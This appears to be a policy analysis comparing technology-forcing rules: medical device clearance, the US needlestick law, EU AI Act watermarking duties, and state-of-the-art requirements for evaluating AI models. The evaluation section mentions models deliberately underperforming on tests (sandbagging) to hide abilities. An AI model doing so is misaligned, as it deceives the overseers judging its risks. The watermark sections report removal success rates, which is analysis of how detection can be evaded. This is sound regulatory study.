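Evidence from recalls is mixed. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked at 156 devices authorized through the 510(k) route that had recalls in the FDA's most serious class between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 44.1% had used a predicate with a recall in the same class, which the rules allow, and 48.1% later served as predicates themselves.

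A larger study covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. But devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. The University of Minnesota, where one of the researchers works, suggests that people may know less about the safety of newer predicates.

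This counts against the claim that old predicates are dangerous, but it does not show that old predicates keep the level of safety up to date. A recall usually means something is wrong with a device, not that better ones exist. A hip implant with a steady 10% revision rate might never be recalled, even after most of its rivals had reached 3%.

Comparisons between approval routes can also mislead. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 71% of 113 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through the 510(k) route, but a high share is unsurprising because most devices use that route. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices approved through the stricter route had 2.7 times the hazard of recall. The stricter route is mainly for the riskiest devices, so this does not mean that clinical trials make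 devices less safe. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through the 510(k) route had a recall, but only 0.3% had one in the most serious class.

The FDA has tried to move manufacturers towards better comparisons without changing the basic rule. In 2019 it began letting manufacturers of some well-understood types of device meet published performance criteria instead of testing against a predicate. The FDA can base these criteria on modern devices, but they stay fixed until it revises them. That year it also asked for comments on whether to publish a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old.

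In September 2023 the FDA proposed guidance recommending that manufacturers choose predicates that perform at least as well as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, and even a binding rule against recalled predicates would not by itself require comparison with the best current device. Since February 2026 the FDA has required manufacturers to follow an international standard on quality management, but this did not change what a 510(k) applicant must compare its device with.

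A low legal minimum does not stop companies from making better devices, since surgeons may choose an implant for its results. Strict approval rules can also make new designs expensive. Rogers found that patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315% when the FDA moved types of device from its strictest class to the middle one. The 510(k) comparison may therefore allow innovation while doing little to make slower companies catch up.

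### Safer needles in American hospitals

The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000 put the duty on the customer instead. Used needles can infect health workers with HIV or hepatitis, and in the late 1990s American hospital staff suffered about 380,000 injuries a year from needles and other contaminated sharp objects. By then companies were selling safer devices, such as syringes whose needles retract after use.

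The U.S. Congress' *Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (2000) requires employers to review their plans every year and document that they have considered and introduced "appropriate commercially available and effective safer medical devices". They must also ask staff who treat patients to help choose the devices. Employers do not have to develop a device that nobody sells, according to *Occupational Exposure to Bloodborne Pathogens; Needlestick and Other Sharps Injuries; Final Rule* (2001) from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency.

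Phillips (2012), in *Impact of Needlestick Safety & Prevention Act (HR5178) on Hospital Worker Injury*, studied 23,908 injuries in 85 hospitals from 1995 to 2005. The injury rate had been rising before the law, but it fell by about 38% in 2001, when the new rules took effect, and then stayed well below its earlier level.

| Measure | Before the law | After the law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100 full-time hospital staff | 4.00 | 2.48 | Phillips |
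| Injuries outside surgery, per 100 beds | 24.1 | 16.5 | Phillips |
| Injuries in surgery, per 100 beds | 6.3 | 6.8 | Phillips |
| Safety models as a share of the intravenous catheters sold by Becton Dickinson (BD) | 25% | 90–95% | Swain |
| Safety models as a share of the injection syringes sold by BD | 5–10% | 60–65% | Swain |

The timing suggests that the law reduced injuries, as does the smaller fall in blood splashes, which the law did not directly address. One New York hospital used no safety devices before the law and switched to them almost completely afterwards, and its injuries fell by 58%. But the hospitals in the larger study took part voluntarily, some joined or left during it, and staff do not report every injury. California and 16 other states had also passed similar laws between 1998 and 2000. A more recent paper, *Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare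 Workers*, describes the evidence on the devices themselves as mixed, though better for drawing blood and giving intravenous injections.

The law did much more to spread safer needles than to get them invented. *The impact of U.S. policies to protect healthcare workers from bloodborne pathogens* (Jagger, Perry and colleagues, 2008) reports that companies had more than 1,000 American patents on devices with such safety features by 1996. Phillips puts the number at more than 2,000 in the decade after 1988. But before 2000, safety models generally had 25% or less of the market for most types of device.

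*Safety-Needle Manufacturers Finally Reaping Rewards* (Swain, 2005) reports that BD, a large needle maker, spent about $300 million on its factories. One of its executives said the company had "ramped up production of safety products we had already developed". BD's revenue from safety products rose from less than $100 million before 2000 to almost $700 million in 2004.

The prospect of a law may still have encouraged the earlier inventions. OSHA had preferred technical protection over other measures since 1987, and BD had begun planning for safety products by the early 1990s. But the AIDS epidemic also created demand, and the patents do not show which mattered more. Designs kept improving after the law passed. On the law's tenth anniversary, Relias Media's *Needlesticks, sharps injuries dropping but safety device push must continue* reported a shift from simple needle shields to devices that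 protect staff without an extra step. Neither patent count shows whether invention sped up after 2000.

### Why hospitals carried the duty

Congress put the duty on hospitals by changing an OSHA standard, and OSHA has authority over employers. The FDA regulates device makers, but it declined to require safer needles. In 2001 the campaign group Public Citizen and a health workers' union petitioned it to ban some conventional devices and set performance standards. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Needle-Bearing Devices; Withdrawal of Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2005) explains that it refused because the injury data did not identify specific devices, so it could not show that any of them posed an "unreasonable and substantial risk". Many commenters also doubted that one standard could cover so many kinds of needle.

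Manufacturers could therefore keep selling needles that most hospitals could no longer lawfully use on patients. *Device makers face no requirements for safety* (2009) reports that Novartis shipped flu vaccine in syringes with fixed conventional needles, although safer alternatives existed. An employer that received these syringes had to find another product or break the rules.

But the arrangement also avoided the ratchet effect. Hospitals do not normally design needles, so they had no technique to hold back. A manufacturer that brought out a safer needle gained customers without taking on a new duty. Since cost alone did not excuse a hospital from using safety devices, manufacturers could expect hospitals to pay for them.

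The duty worked less well when staff resisted the new devices. Surgeons could use suture needles with blunt tips, but these had less than 5% of the market, and injuries in surgery did not fall. OSHA's rule lets employers reject a device that would be unsafe for a patient, which allows for clinical judgement but may also let staff keep using older devices out of habit. Jagger and colleagues report that clinics and other smaller workplaces adopted fewer safety devices than hospitals and faced weaker enforcement. Between 2001 and 2007, OSHA issued 144 citations for failing to use safety devices. The fines averaged only about $2,700, though hospitals also feared bad publicity.

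New suppliers still needed access to hospitals. Retractable Technologies, a small company, made a syringe whose needle retracted automatically. *Innovate4Health* (2017), from the intellectual property research centre C-IP2, explains that hospital purchasing favoured large, established sellers. Retractable Technologies sued BD and several purchasing groups, and BD paid $100 million to settle in 2004.

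### What to compare with, and who should act

The three systems would respond differently if a company brought out a product that halved the risk of injury.

| Rule | Who has to act | Comparison | Effect of the better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Current treatments and their results | The level rises once there is enough evidence and somebody reviews older products |
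| US 510(k) route | Manufacturer | An earlier device that the manufacturer chooses | The legal minimum stays the same |
| US needlestick law | Employer | Safer devices already on sale | Employers have to consider it at their next annual review |

A comparison raises the level only if it includes the better product. The EU rule includes that product in principle, but a regulator needs enough staff and data to apply the rule to products already on the market. The American needlestick law relied on thousands of employers to make the comparison every year, with help from staff who would benefit from a safer device. Their purchases rewarded companies that already had better needles, but hospitals did not have to fund the development of new ones.

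A similar duty could help with AI when a business can choose between suppliers. A news agency, for instance, might have to use the image generator with the most durable watermark among those that suit its work. This would give developers a reason to improve their watermarks, because a better one would bring in customers. The duty would not help much with testing models for dangerous abilities, since few customers could judge the tests and most of the people at risk would not be customers.

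## Marking AI-generated content: a duty limited by technical feasibility

A news agency can choose the image generator with the most durable watermark only if generators mark their images and someone measures how long the marks last. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the marks but leaves most of the measuring to the companies that apply them. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the EU market had until 2 December, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

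### What the article asks for

Marks and detectors have to be reliable, robust, interoperable and effective. A fake photograph of a flooded railway station can illustrate how the European Commission reads these words. A *reliable* detector recognises the original file as artificial and does not flag genuine photographs. A *robust* one still works after somebody has compressed the picture or tried to strip the mark. The solution is *interoperable* if a journalist can check the picture without knowing whose model made it, and *effective* if the result helps the journalist see that the picture is artificial. A mark that nobody can check is not enough, so the provider also has to offer a means of detection.

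Providers must do all of this only as far as it is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Cost can reduce the duty where a strong mark would achieve little. A car's navigation system may rely on weaker marks if its output cannot leave the car, and internal engineering documents may need no mark at all. A video game that generates scenes live, without storing them, may also leave them unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible and the players know that AI made the scenes.

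Most of these exemptions cover content that few outsiders will see, so they give developers little reason to neglect watermarks. The exemption for live scenes comes closest to supporting the critics' argument, because a game company that found a way to mark such scenes would lose its exemption.

The Commission's test of feasibility seems to have changed little during drafting. According to Covington, the Commission had already referred to "currently available technology and methods" in its draft guidelines of May 2026, and had concluded that no single technique had all four qualities. It kept both points in the final guidelines of July.

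### What signatories promise

The Marking Code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), gives providers a more detailed list of measures. Signatories must carry out the measures introduced with "will", while those introduced with "encouraged" or "may" are voluntary.

For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories will normally apply two layers of marking. The first is digitally signed metadata, which is attached to the file and shows whether anyone has tampered with it, and the second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Metadata can hold more information, but OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) points out that a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it. A watermark can survive both. The two-layer rule applies until a single technique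 meets all four requirements.

A chatbot's reply pasted into an email has no file to hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed this threshold with major providers and that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. She may well be right about quality, but the discussions mean that the companies under the duty helped to decide where it starts.

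The Code's robustness measure applies only "to the extent technically feasible" and sets no minimum success rate. Within that limit, marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Text marks should survive word substitution, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, but they choose which attacks are plausible enough to consider.

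Signatories will test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry best practice until recognised benchmarks exist. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to. Volkswagen, by contrast, had to pass a test written by someone else. An authority can review a signatory's results, but if every company uses its own texts, edits and error rates, the authority will have trouble telling which mark is best and raising the minimum standard for the others.

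Interoperability is the only one of the four qualities with a date attached. By 2 February 2027, signatories will make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of several ways:

- a standard way to send a query to the right company's detector
- a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
- another solution that works about as well

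The deadline is suitable for interoperability because interoperability depends largely on coordination, which companies can deliver by a fixed date if they have to. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, divided the available methods for text into five groups and found that none could be interoperable unless providers agreed with one another and with the authorities. Nobody can be as confident that companies will have a watermark that survives paraphrasing by next February.

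### Where a weak technique means a lighter duty

Bontcheva and colleagues let signatory providers offer an unreliable text detector only to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and fact-checkers, because a wrong or uncertain result could mislead people. The restriction must end once more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

This sensibly protects a student whose own essay happens to trigger the detector, but it also gives providers a reason not to improve detection. A public detector lets teachers and employers catch the provider's own customers, and it lets attackers check whether they have removed a mark. The limits of the current technique help a provider that would rather avoid both outcomes. Its own research alone cannot end the exemption, because a better detector counts as the state of the art only after others adopt it. The exemption is therefore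 safest if no provider starts using a better detector.

The Code also leaves forensic detection of unmarked content optional because the technique is immature. Only signatories that offer it have to meet the Code's privacy and disclosure rules for it and make their best efforts to keep it in line with the state of the art.

Measure 3.5 of the Code, which covers research, is also optional. Signatories are "encouraged" to invest in better marks and detectors, create public benchmarks and help find weaknesses, as far as their resources allow. The glossary of verbs at the start of the Code describes such measures as "not legally required". The Commission makes the same distinction on its page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, where it also says that the Code adds no duties to those in the Act. A signatory can therefore comply fully without spending anything on inventing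 better techniques, provided it adopts those that others invent.

### How a text watermark works, and why editing weakens it

The state of text watermarking helps show how much of this leniency is deserved. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark replaces the random numbers used in that choice with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. In Scott Aaronson's 2022 design, each candidate word gets a number u between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the highest u^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Averaged over many keys, each word is still chosen with probability p, but the chosen words tend to have high values of u.

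Anybody with the key can recalculate u for each word in a passage and add up the results:

score = −Σ ln(1 − u)

In unmarked text, each word adds 1 to the score on average. In watermarked text, a word picked from two equally likely options adds 1.5 on average, but a word that was the only option still adds an average of 1, because the watermark could not affect which word was picked.

Suppose a marked passage has 200 words, and half of them were choices between two equally likely words. Its expected score is 250. Only about 1% of unmarked passages of that length score above 234, so the detector will usually find the mark. Then somebody changes a quarter of the words at random. If the software used the previous four words to calculate each number, a word keeps its signal only if it and the four words before it are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or 24%. The expected score falls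 to about 212, well below the threshold. A passage edited this way would need about 1,600 words for its expected score to reach the threshold for its length.

OpenAI's published tests of its text watermark, textGrain, show a similar drop. The detector's target false alarm rate was 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

| Text | Share of marked passages found |
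|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Mathematics | "Substantially lower" |
| After a quarter of the words change | 17% |

These error rates support the drafters' caution about public access. If 100 out of 1,000 short passages came from OpenAI's models, the detector would find about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900, so roughly one flag in ten would be wrong. If users had changed a quarter of the words in every marked passage, the detector would find 17 and still wrongly flag 9, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

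The Code also lists word substitution among the ordinary changes that marks should survive. A detection rate of 17% can satisfy that measure only because of the words "to the extent technically feasible".

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that an earlier type of watermark remained detectable after heavy paraphrasing by people, provided that the detector had about 800 tokens to analyze on average. The false alarm rate was one in 100,000, much lower than OpenAI's.

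Some improvement is possible. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) describes a variant of Google's text watermark that also considers the meaning of the text. Its average F1 score, which combines missed marks and false alarms, was 11.1% higher than the original's across four kinds of attack. Under the Commission's definition, a research result like this does not yet count as the state of the art.

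### Images, audio and the theoretical limits

Most published tests of image and audio marks predate the legal duty. Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that redrawing an image with another model removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one scheme, RivaGAN, while more ordinary distortions removed at most 3%. In a competition at the NeurIPS conference that year, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks from a set of test images with little visible damage. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio schemes against 22 types of attack, and none of the schemes withstood them all.

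None of these tests shows how well the biggest companies' current marks work. OpenAI adopted SynthID, Google's watermark, for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. It describes the mark as durable through changes such as screenshots, but its announcement gives no survival rates. An authority could ask for those rates, but a buyer such as the news agency would have to rely on OpenAI's description.

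Mathematicians have also found limits that research cannot remove. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under fairly natural assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attacker who can judge whether an altered text or picture is still good. Other cryptographers have proved that a mark can be unremovable if the attacker knows less than the model about what makes a text good. In their tests on two small language models, the strongest attack brought the detection rate down to 50% only by reducing the text's quality to zero out of 100. The two results are compatible because they assume attackers of different ability. A determined expert with a good model of their own will probably always be able to remove a mark, but someone with less skill or time might not.

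No one could comply with a law that required marks to survive every attack, so some kind of feasibility clause is therefore hard to avoid. But the proofs do not show how close today's products are to the limit. The gap between 17% and what is achievable could be large or small, and OpenAI knows more about it than any authority does.

Puccetti found that the text marks that are hardest to remove are easier to abuse. Somebody can change a few words to make a harmless text offensive, and the surviving mark will attribute the result to the provider. Signed metadata avoids this problem but is easy to remove. A company can therefore give a respectable reason for not using the most durable mark, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that is the real reason.

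Cost is a weaker excuse, at least for text. Puccetti found that marking text takes little computing compared with generating it and does not noticeably reduce its quality. In the critics' watermark example, the durable mark cost an extra €6 million a year to run. If the real difference is much smaller, developers save much less by leaving the technique immature, and the main disadvantage of a better mark is its effect on customers.

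### The watermark that OpenAI did not release

The first time OpenAI considered marking its text, it worried about losing customers. In August 2024 The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year, but its staff disagreed about whether to release them. In a survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival's product did not. In public, OpenAI gave other reasons, saying that bad actors could get around the mark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-native English speakers.

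This is a documented case of an AI developer finishing a marking technique and withholding it, which is stronger evidence than the disputes over cars, guns and saws provide. But it does not show a ratchet effect, because no marking duty applied in 2023 or 2024 and OpenAI was reportedly worried about losing users, not about a stricter rule. It would have had the same reason to wait without the AI Act.

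The duty then changed developers' incentives, because rivals had to mark their text too. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, adopted to comply with the AI Act. On 5 October OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, also in response to the Act.

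OpenAI's rollout of its text watermark is good evidence that the law caused the change. The company planned to mark eligible text over the following weeks in the EU, where the law requires it. Elsewhere it would leave text unmarked by default, although business customers anywhere could switch the watermark on for some models. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but says this is because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It even marks translations, which the Commission's guidelines exempt.

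It is less clear whether the duty also led to research. OpenAI had worked on text watermarks for years before the duty applied. But textGrain appears to be new, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a response to the EU rules. TextGrain combines two earlier designs to keep the model's probabilities intact and make repetitive text less likely. This weakens the signal, which makes the watermark harder to detect. OpenAI says that textGrain did at least as well as SynthID's text watermark and other methods in its own comparisons, but it gave no figures, so its claim and the paper's could both be true.

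If the outside analysis is right, the research went partly into making the mark less of a nuisance to users, which is what the critics expect under a feasibility limit. But one product is not enough to establish a pattern, and companies may be more willing to keep a mark switched on if it annoys users less.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". That description is fair for a detection rate of 17%, but a company would also want an authority to believe it. For now, OpenAI limits access to its text detector to researchers and expert organisations it approves, as the Code allows.

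OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source, which would make it easier for outsiders to test and improve. Google has already released its text watermark as open source, according to InfoQ (2026). A developer that wanted to keep the duty light would have little reason to help outsiders do this.

### What rewards a better mark

The Marking Code offers one direct reward for invention. A signatory may replace the two layers with another technique, possibly a single one, if the signatory can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good on all four qualities. Bontcheva and colleagues present this as a way to promote innovation. The reward is probably small, because signed metadata is cheap to add and many companies would keep it anyway for the information it holds. The inventor also has to prove equal performance without a recognised benchmark.

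A company that supplies marks or detectors has more to gain. The Code lets providers use these suppliers' tools and lets the suppliers sign it too. Signatories include specialists such as Trufo and Label4ai. A small supplier with a more durable watermark could use its signature to reassure customers, who remain responsible for their own compliance.

Google, one of the companies under the duty, has been the most successful supplier of marking technology so far. Its SynthID marks OpenAI's images and audio, and Claude's text carries a version of it. Sharing SynthID spreads a good technique quickly and helps with interoperability, but it also means that none of the rivals using it gains a lead from it, and that a weakness in it would affect several of the largest developers at once. The exception is text, where OpenAI's textGrain now competes with Google's design.

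The European Commission has also set up the Code's two task forces, partly to advance the state of the art, and planned to launch them in September 2026. The task force for providers could matter a great deal, because the AI Office will consult it before endorsing benchmarks. A common test with published results would let buyers compare marks and let authorities recognise better ones. But the task force's members are the companies whose marks would be tested, and poor results would embarrass them, so they may prefer an easy test. The AI Office could reduce that risk by giving universities and independent testers a large part in designing the test.

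By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers and 219 had signed the section for organisations that publish AI-generated content. Some signed both, so the total was 266, up from about 190 at the end of July. The providers that signed include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list, though they may comply in other ways.

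A signature is a promise, and it is little evidence of what a product does. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied and found adequate machine-readable marks in only 38%. Repeating that count in 2027 would be an easy way to measure how much the law has increased adoption, but measuring the marks' durability would also require editing the images and running the detectors.

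The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. If it waits until mid-2028 and a company releases a much better watermark in early 2027, more than a year could pass without the Code requiring rivals to match it. In principle, the Act requires them to keep up in the meantime.

### Chinese and Californian rules

China chose a less ambitious duty that leaves less room for argument. Since 1 September 2025, its rules have required companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The label must identify the content as AI-generated and give the provider's name or code. Many kinds of content also need a label that people can see or hear. A compulsory national standard sets the format. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

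Any competent company can write a line of metadata, so the Chinese rule needs no feasibility clause for its main requirement. An inspector can check compliance by opening the file. But the label is easy to remove, and the duty does not become stricter when watermarks improve, so a Chinese developer has no legal reason to invent a more durable mark or to hide one it has invented.

California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the European approach. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must include in this content a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". They must also offer the public a free detection tool. The legislature passed the law in 2024 and later moved its start from January to 2 August 2026, the day the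 EU's duty began.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes, above 200 tokens under the Code | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark for most content under the Code | Metadata; watermark encouraged | Disclosure that is very hard to remove |
| Does feasibility limit durability? | Yes | No durability requirement for metadata | Yes |
| Link to current practice | Generally acknowledged state of the art | National standard | Widely accepted industry standards |
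| Public detector | Yes, but providers may restrict it for text | Platforms check the metadata | Yes |

California's legislators left out text, the type of content for which marks work worst. That spares providers a duty they couldn't reliably meet, but it also gives them no reason to improve text marks. The EU included text and accepted weak results for now, and two of the largest developers have since introduced text watermarks because of the EU's rule.

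China also requires content platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and to tell users when they find one. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users. The EU's Marking Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata marks. If a platform strips an image's label on upload, the image is no easier to recognise as AI-generated than one that was never labelled. Most platforms that strip these labels could stop doing so with existing techniques.

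## Evaluating AI models: a duty to match at least the state of the art

Checking whether an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon takes weeks, and a reassuring result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act therefore regulates the tests themselves. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking them to find weaknesses.

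The GPAI Code, by Samwald and colleagues, is stricter. Signatories promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating a model, for working out how its abilities could lead to large-scale harm (risk modelling), and for drawing out everything it can do (*elicitation*).

Elicitation matters because a model can fail a test even when it has the underlying ability. It may lack a tool it needs, refuse to answer or deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model gets a dangerous laboratory procedure right in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The Code therefore requires testers to match the skills and tools of the people likely to misuse the model.

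None of these rules has a feasibility clause. Signatories must even ensure that their results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test, although they may show this by documenting how the test differs from real use. The Code is stricter about evaluations than about safeguards. A safeguard only has to be "appropriate", which can mean ordinary best practice, but signatories must use advanced methods to test whether it works.

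### Common practice is no defence

Best practice under the Code depends on what a small group of companies accept. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 providers. If all of them tested for biological knowledge with the same multiple-choice questions, using those questions would be best practice but not the state of the art. Judge Hand drew a similar distinction in a lawsuit about tugboat radios.

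Read literally, the definition leads to an odd result if every provider adopts a university's excellent new test. The test becomes best practice, so the state of the art would have to be something better, even if nothing better exists. A sensible authority would instead ask whether a better method, supported by good evidence, existed when the company ran its tests.

Signatories must keep a written justification for the methods they rely on and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company therefore makes the first claim about what the state of the art is, and that claim may go unchecked. The arrangement may also be temporary, because Article 55(2), as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears.

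### When a company cannot find an evaluator

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their models. The Code excuses a company that fails to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and good information security. They must not depend financially on the developer, which might exclude a small firm that earns most of its income from that developer.

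The developer influences whether it finds an evaluator, because it decides what to pay and when to start looking. The Code treats 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations. Together with the public call, that makes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract. A developer that starts late or pays badly could easily end up without an evaluator.

A company that uses this exception still has to justify it to the AI Office and count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If the AI Office enforces these requirements strictly, a shortage of evaluators makes it harder to release a model, which gives developers a reason to help new evaluators get started. But the shortage saves developers time and money if the AI Office accepts a brief explanation.

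### Models that resemble an older one

A company also does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to a *safe reference model*. The new model must score no higher on state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and must not create materially different risks. This resembles the American 510(k) route for medical devices, which also allows comparison with products that predate the rules. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

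Companies cannot use this exception for the most capable new models, because those models score higher than anything before them. It mainly helps companies releasing smaller or cheaper models, and these companies still have to assess the risks themselves.

The level could still drift, as it can with medical devices. Companies may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk, and a newer model can become a reference once it has completed the assessment. If each of five successive models scored two points above its reference and then became the reference for the next, the fifth would be ten points above the original. The Code does not clearly prevent such a chain.

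An outdated benchmark would make drift harder to notice. If two models both answer nearly every question correctly, their scores cannot show that one is more capable. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out such a benchmark, but only if someone recognises that it is out of date.

### A proposal for locating the forefront

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, propose a way to settle these questions. They argue that if the state of the art goes beyond what providers accept, providers' acceptance cannot define it, so academics, civil society and independent experts have to take part in deciding what it is. The memo is not official guidance, though one of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

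The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the think tank that helped produce the memo, explains its three criteria for a state-of-the-art measure:

- **Availability:** providers can feasibly adopt the measure, so it is not just an aspiration. The inventor may keep some details secret if publishing them would create a security risk or make the measure less effective.
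- **Proportionality:** the measure offers the best balance of effectiveness and burden. If risks are high or uncertain, precaution can justify a more demanding measure at greater cost.
- **Verifiability:** independent experts can examine the evidence. This requires clear documentation and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

The memo also proposes a three-step process. Experts first look for gaps, such as a new risk that no existing test covers. Anyone, including a company or a university, can then develop a measure and send the evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office decides whether the measure meets the criteria and announces the result, with help from its Scientific Panel of independent experts where necessary.

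To make this work, Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to publish guidance on judging effectiveness, set up secure channels for evidence and give the Scientific Panel a formal role in disputes. They also want it to consult existing networks of experts regularly and keep a register of state-of-the-art measures. The register would give outsiders an overview but restrict access to sensitive details.

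A register would let a public body recognise a method that no developer wanted, as California's board could with exhaust devices. It would have to be updated often, or companies could treat an old entry as sufficient. Publishing the details of a test could also help developers train their models to pass it, which is a good reason to restrict access to some of those details.

### Applying the criteria to a new method

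Suppose a university group invents a way to detect hidden abilities by examining a model's internal calculations. The group plants hidden abilities in small, openly available models. The new method finds 90% of these abilities, while ordinary tests find 40%. Running the method on one of the most advanced models would cost €2 million. Three of ten developers already have the necessary software, and the other seven would need a year to build it.

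The method looks verifiable, because other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same small models. But they cannot show that it works on the most advanced models without access to those models' internal calculations. The Code allows for such access in evaluations before release, where appropriate. After release, a developer may give evaluators access through an ordinary online interface, which usually shows only the model's answers. A developer that disliked the method could delay its recognition by offering only that interface.

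Proportionality is easier to judge. A cost of €2 million is small for a company that spent hundreds of millions training its model. A smaller company with a much less capable model might reasonably ask to use a cheaper test.

Availability is the hardest criterion to apply because the summary does not specify how many providers must be able to adopt a measure. If all ten must be able to run it, the slowest developer sets the level for everyone and companies benefit from not building the software it needs, which would reintroduce the feasibility limit. If one is enough, seven companies fall short of the duty as soon as the AI Office recognises the measure.

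A better reading is that a method is available once a competent developer could adopt it within a reasonable time. The AI Office could then recognise the university's method immediately and give the seven companies a year to prepare. The D.C. Circuit interpreted "available" similarly when it let the EPA predict what carmakers could finish before their deadline.

Even then, no company would have to use a test that nobody had invented. But a university could make the duty stricter by inventing a better test, without bringing a product to market. That is harder under Article 50(2). Weak tests also would not excuse an unacceptable risk, because the Code separately requires risks to be acceptable.

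### A better test can block a release

A developer that improves its watermark may have to pay more to run it. A developer that improves its evaluations may discover that it can't release its most valuable product. Let *q* be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, *d₁* and *d₂* the chances that the old and new tests find it, *c* the extra cost of the new test and *L* the loss from a blocked or delayed release. The new test then costs the developer, on average:

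expected cost = c + q(d₂ − d₁)L

Suppose the probability of a dangerous ability is 10%, a delay would cost €400 million and the university's method works as well on this model as on the small ones. The expected cost of the test is then €2 million to run it plus €20 million for the delay it might cause.

The test also benefits the developer, which avoids releasing a dangerous model and paying for the consequences. If those consequences would cost the company €300 million, the expected benefit is only €15 million, so the company is better off with the old test even if the new one is free. If the total harm to society would be €5 billion, the expected benefit to everyone is €250 million.

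Public funding could therefore pay for inventing a better test without making developers want to use it. The same problem discouraged the chemical manufacturers Wagner describes from testing their products. In this example, the company would choose to run the test only if releasing a dangerous model would cost it more than €440 million, for instance through liability.

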